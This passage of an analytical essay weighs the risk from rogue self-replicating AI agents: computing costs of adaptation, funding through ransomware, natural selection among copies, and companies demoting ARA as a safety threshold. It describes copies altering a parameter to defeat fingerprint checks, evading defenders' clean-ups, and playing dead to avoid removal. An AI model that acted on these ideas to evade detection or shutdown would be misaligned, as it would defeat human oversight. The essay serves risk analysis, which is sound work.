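Hobson also suggests that rogue agents good enough at hacking could end up with more computing power than the AI companies. This seems unlikely, because few exploitable machines can run a capable model. Even an agent that broke into most of the world's computers would gain comparatively few suitable chips.

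### Replication with a company's help

Another commenter under the essay argues that AI will replicate with human help before it does so autonomously. In the commenter's scenario, a company sells the services of an AI agent, makes money, and rents more computers to expand. It lets the agent do some of the work of setting up new copies and learn from its results in whatever direction raises profit. People can still shut down any copy that malfunctions.

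Rogue copies would have to compete with the company's agents for work, which is one reason to doubt that the copies could support themselves. The commenter finds the company's agents less alarming than rogue copies in one respect, because they have legal owners whom the AI would have to bribe, persuade or blackmail before it could act freely, but more alarming in another, because each step looks like ordinary business and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

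This scenario blurs the line between rogue agents, as METR defines them, and other agents. A company could keep the legal right to shut down its agents long after doing so had become too expensive to consider. The agents would then be about as hard to remove as rogue ones, but would have much better access to money and hardware.

People might also tolerate rogue copies more than Ngo assumes. A third commenter knew of no law against an autonomous AI existing, and gave only about a 60 percent chance that humanity would hunt down all such systems. If some of them behaved like small, law-abiding companies, people who wanted them gone would have to argue from theory against a record of harmless conduct.

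### Four kinds of adaptation

Ngo's argument depends on how much a rogue population could improve with the computing power it has. "Adaptation" can mean that an agent changes its tactics, improves its harness, fine-tunes its weights, or trains a new model from scratch, and these require very different amounts of computing power.

A common approximation for the last two is that training takes about

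6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For a 27-billion-parameter model, that is 162 billion operations per token. Assume that an A100 manages 125 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $1.50 an hour.

| Kind of adaptation | Example | Computing time on one A100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing tactics | Ten minutes of reasoning about a failure | 10 minutes | $0.25 |
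| Improving the harness | A week spent rewriting tools and notes | 168 hours | $252 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 million tokens of examples | 3.6 hours | $5.40 |
| Training a new model of the same size | 15 trillion tokens | 5.4 million hours | $8.1 million |
| Training with 100 times as much computing | A larger model and more data | 540 million hours | $810 million |

These costs cover a single successful attempt and exclude staff, data and failed experiments. Fine-tuning by trial and error costs more than the table shows, because the agent first has to generate the attempts it learns from. Even so, a hundred fine-tuning runs of this size would cost only $540.

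Almost any surviving population could therefore afford the first three. One tactic Rohlf mentions is for an agent running out of money to accept lower precision, and so less accurate output, to make its resources last longer. Improving the harness can also help, as it did in Anthropic's experiment when Qwen agents passed notes on to their successors.

Fine-tuning can improve a model more than its price suggests. In February 2025, researchers released s1, a set of about 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning. Anyone can use it to cheaply turn an older model such as Llama 3 405B into one that reasons at length before it answers, which was harder when Meta released that model in July 2024. A rogue population could use such discoveries as soon as they were published. But fine-tuning mostly brings out or sharpens what a model can already nearly do, and it won't reliably turn a weak model into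 a leading one.

By the earlier estimate, 1 percent of the ransomware market would support about 620 copies on A100s. To train a successor with 27 billion parameters, those copies would have to use all their chips for about a year and earn nothing in the meantime. The result might be no better than a model they could download for free.

The copies' chips would also be scattered, which would slow training. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, about 54 GB for a model of this size. Sending that much data over a connection of one gigabit a second takes more than seven minutes, while 620 chips might need eight seconds for the calculation between exchanges. Some training methods exchange results less often, but a scattered population would still be at a severe disadvantage to a data centre.

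Kinniment and colleagues' example of a step to the next generation of models is a hundredfold increase in effective computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Without better methods, a hundredfold increase over the 27-billion-parameter model would cost $810 million, nearly as much as all the ransomware payments Chainalysis counted for 2025. These figures support Rohlf's doubt that lawful work could pay for new models, but not his suggestion that cybercrime might, unless the models were small or the criminals extraordinarily successful.

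A population of copies could improve more easily by using other people's progress, either downloading each new open-weight model or trying to steal a closed one. In his exchange with Ngo, Segerie expects the main improvements to come from the open-source community, as people find ways to shrink models and run them on scattered hardware. This seems right, and it means the population could keep improving without doing any research. But it would usually stay behind the companies that do the research, and each change of model would raise Salib's question of whether the old agent could trust its successor.

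### If the leading companies slow down

The population's disadvantage in computing power matters less if its competitors stop developing AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who largely agrees with Ngo, still worries that governments or companies may want to slow down AI development because it has become too dangerous, and that rogue systems could keep improving in the meantime. Other AI projects need human employees, which makes them easier to find and shut down than rogue systems.

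Ngo answers that a world able to pause AI development could easily hold back rogue AI as well. He compares the leading AI projects to the United States and China racing to build a terrible new weapon, and rogue AI to North Korea's weapons programme. If the two large powers had the will to stop their own race, they could also deal with the smaller problem of North Korea.

Greenblatt thinks Ngo is probably right (about 60 percent), but does not find that reassuring enough. He suggests that having quite powerful AI systems in the wild might reduce the chance that a serious attempt to slow down works by 20 percent. If he means a relative reduction, a 50 percent chance of success would fall to 40 percent.

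How much a pause would help the rogue systems depends on how many of them there are. The hundredfold training run in the table would take about a year on 62,000 A100s, roughly the number that the whole ransomware market could rent, but about a century on 620. A small population would therefore gain almost nothing from a two-year pause in developing new models, while a very large one might catch up with the companies that had paused, if it could solve the problem of training on scattered chips.

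The pause would have to cover open-weight releases to have much effect on a small population of copies. If other developers kept publishing better models, a few hundred copies could keep improving by downloading them.

### Natural selection

Segerie argues that once people can't get rid of a population of AI copies, selection will push it toward full takeover. The argument is based on three conditions from biology: members of the population must differ, they must pass on their differences when they reproduce, and some differences must help them survive or reproduce. If all three hold, the helpful differences become more common without anyone intending it.

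Exact copies meet only the second condition. Suppose a thousand replicas run identical weights with identical harnesses, and defenders remove half of them. The survivors lasted because of the machines they happened to run on, so their descendants will be no better at surviving than descendants of the removed replicas would have been. In biology, copying errors introduce new differences, but computers rarely make errors when copying files and can check for them.

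Agents write different notes, change their tools, and may fine-tune themselves, so copying errors would cause only a minority of the differences between AI copies. Segerie mentions that a system could alter its weights just enough to defeat a SHA-256 check, which identifies a file by a digital fingerprint. Changing a single parameter would be enough. People could also add variety by releasing many different agents.

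Variation is easiest in agents that do not carry their own model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, considers agents such as those built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Each agent gets its reasoning from a model that runs elsewhere, and about 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish it from other agents. Adding a line to those files is a mutation that the next copy inherits. Two agents can also combine their files, so a useful trick could spread between lineages. However, the underlying model limits how much they can gain this way.

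A simple calculation shows how fast selection might work. Suppose 1 percent of a population has a helpful difference that raises its reproduction number from 1.2 to 1.3. The ratio of the new type to the old starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.3/1.2 each generation, so the new type reaches half the population after g generations, where

(1.3/1.2)^g = 99.

This gives about 57 generations, which would take 19 months if each lasted ten days. Ngo considers the natural-selection argument weak, and Segerie accepts his point that evolution is slow compared with deliberate design. In 19 months, an AI company or an open-source developer could release several new models.

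Defenders could accidentally make selection much faster. If they learn to spot the common type and cut its reproduction number to 0.6, while the unusual 1 percent stays at 1.2, the ratio of unusual to common copies doubles every generation. The unusual type then makes up half the population in under seven generations, or about 66 days. A clean-up favours the copies it fails to recognise, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This requires some copies to differ already, but the difference can be as small as a changed fingerprint.

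Selection of this kind favours copies that persist, and these need not be copies that try to take over. Segerie himself gives the example of an AI that plays dead to avoid removal. An agent that does quiet, useful work may last longer than one that attacks a power grid, because fewer people will look for it. Selection could still produce dangerous copies if aggression brought in enough resources to outweigh the attention it drew. Selection alone would not make thousands of separate copies cooperate on a long plan, since copies that gave up resources for the plan would tend to leave fewer descendants than the rest.

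### When a small share matters

A rogue population's share of all AI is a good guide to how much it matters when harm depends on the total amount of work done. If there were 10 million lawful copies and 10,000 rogue ones of equal ability, the rogue copies would do about 0.1 percent of the world's AI labour and would have little chance of dominating an industry or outpacing everyone else's research.

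The share is a poor guide to the risk of harms that need only one or a few actors. That risk depends on how many actors might try and how likely each is to do so. The invented numbers in this table show how a small group could contribute as much risk as a large one.

| Group | Number | Yearly chance that each one tries | Expected attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful copies | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 |
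| Rogue copies | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| Criminals with the same model | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

Each rogue copy is a thousand times more likely than a lawful one to try to do harm, so the rogue copies add as much risk as a thousand times as many lawful ones. That difference could arise if companies monitor their agents and cut off the ones that misbehave. The criminals in this example are the largest danger, although there are only a thousand, because they may already want to do harm.

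Treating each copy as a separate chance of an attack is also misleading, because 10,000 copies with the same weights, unlike 10,000 people, will tend to make the same decision in the same situation. More copies add little risk if their training makes them unwilling to attempt a mass killing, but if it makes them willing, thousands may try, and an estimate that assigns each copy a small, separate chance badly understates the danger.

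Compared with what human criminals already do, a rogue AI population would add least to profitable crimes. Human gangs already use ransomware, and AI copies that did the same would partly compete with them for victims, so total losses might rise much less than the copies' own income. The copies would add more to harms that few people want to cause, and an agent could keep working toward such a harm for years if its copies survived.

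Criminals also have advantages, because they can rent a laboratory, meet a supplier or walk into an office, whereas an AI system would have to hire or trick someone into doing these things. The rogue population would be most dangerous where the work is almost entirely digital, a few attackers can do great damage, and ordinary criminals have little reason to attack. Destructive worms fit this description fairly well, though among human attackers, states and vandals are probably the most likely to release one.

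One commenter under Segerie's essay did not think that ARA would lead directly to overall loss of control, but thought it could disrupt the digital world as much as a major solar flare, taking down banking and making almost every connected device suspect. *Personality Self-Replicators* expects milder harm from agents that copy only their text files. It compares them to computer viruses, which cost people money and damage trust but do not threaten civilisation.

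According to the essay, models that copy their own weights are much more dangerous because a model able to do so would be advanced enough for takeover to be a real risk. Palisade's experiments weakened that reasoning a few weeks later, when a fairly small model copied itself, though only onto easy targets. Models can evidently learn to do this long before they pose a serious risk of takeover.

### Benchmark or threat model

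The danger from rogue copies is very uncertain, but Ngo says the inventors of ARA introduced it mainly as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure. He says people later lost sight of the distinction between a benchmark and a threat model. He adds that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, told him he regrets how far people treat ARA as a threat model in its own right. This is Ngo's account of a conversation, and Christiano might put it differently.

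The paper only partly supports Ngo. Kinniment and colleagues present ARA as a threshold that helps to bound risk, and as something to measure and forecast. But they also call it a dangerous capability and describe what large numbers of copies might do, which is a brief threat model. Hjalmar Wijk, a co-author, argued in the exchange under Segerie's essay that people might find it hard to shut down every rogue system of roughly human ability. But he said he was not claiming that a massive disaster caused by fairly dumb replicating agents should be a main focus.

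The ARA benchmark is useful if ARA is easier than the threats people fear. An agent that can't rent a server and install itself probably can't carry out a complicated takeover either, so failing the benchmark is reassuring. Greenblatt defends the benchmark on these grounds. Ngo agrees that ruling out ARA rules out most danger, but he thinks this is because the bar is so low. He says more plausible threats need expert or superhuman hacking, so an agent that passes may still be far from dangerous.

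By 2026, it looked less clear which skills were harder for AI. The break-in at Hugging Face had involved expert-level hacking, while no agent had publicly shown that it could earn enough to cover its costs for months. A model might therefore fail a test of autonomous replication and adaptation because it can't open an account or keep a budget, and still be a very dangerous hacker. Failing the test is now less reassuring than it was when all the relevant skills seemed to be improving together.

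### How companies changed their rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given ARA less weight in their safety policies. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, ARA no longer triggers ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards. OpenAI made its change in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

Air and colleagues describe these changes but do not give the companies' reasons. The changes are consistent with Ngo's view. If ARA is mainly a proxy, a company could sensibly respond to a high score by running more tests, and reserve its strictest safeguards for skills that do harm more directly, such as hacking or automating AI research.

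But the companies may have relaxed the old rule because it was becoming more likely to burden them, as success rates on AISI's replication tests were rising steeply in those years. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

Demoting ARA also has a drawback, because Kinniment and colleagues designed their threshold to be useful even after a model is stolen. If a model could support itself outside its developer's network, the developer has a reason to guard its weights more carefully, even if the model is no better than an average criminal at anything else. Other thresholds may lead a company to adopt the same security, but only if the model also crosses one of them.

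These policies bind only the companies that write them. For an open-weight model, the decision that matters comes before release.
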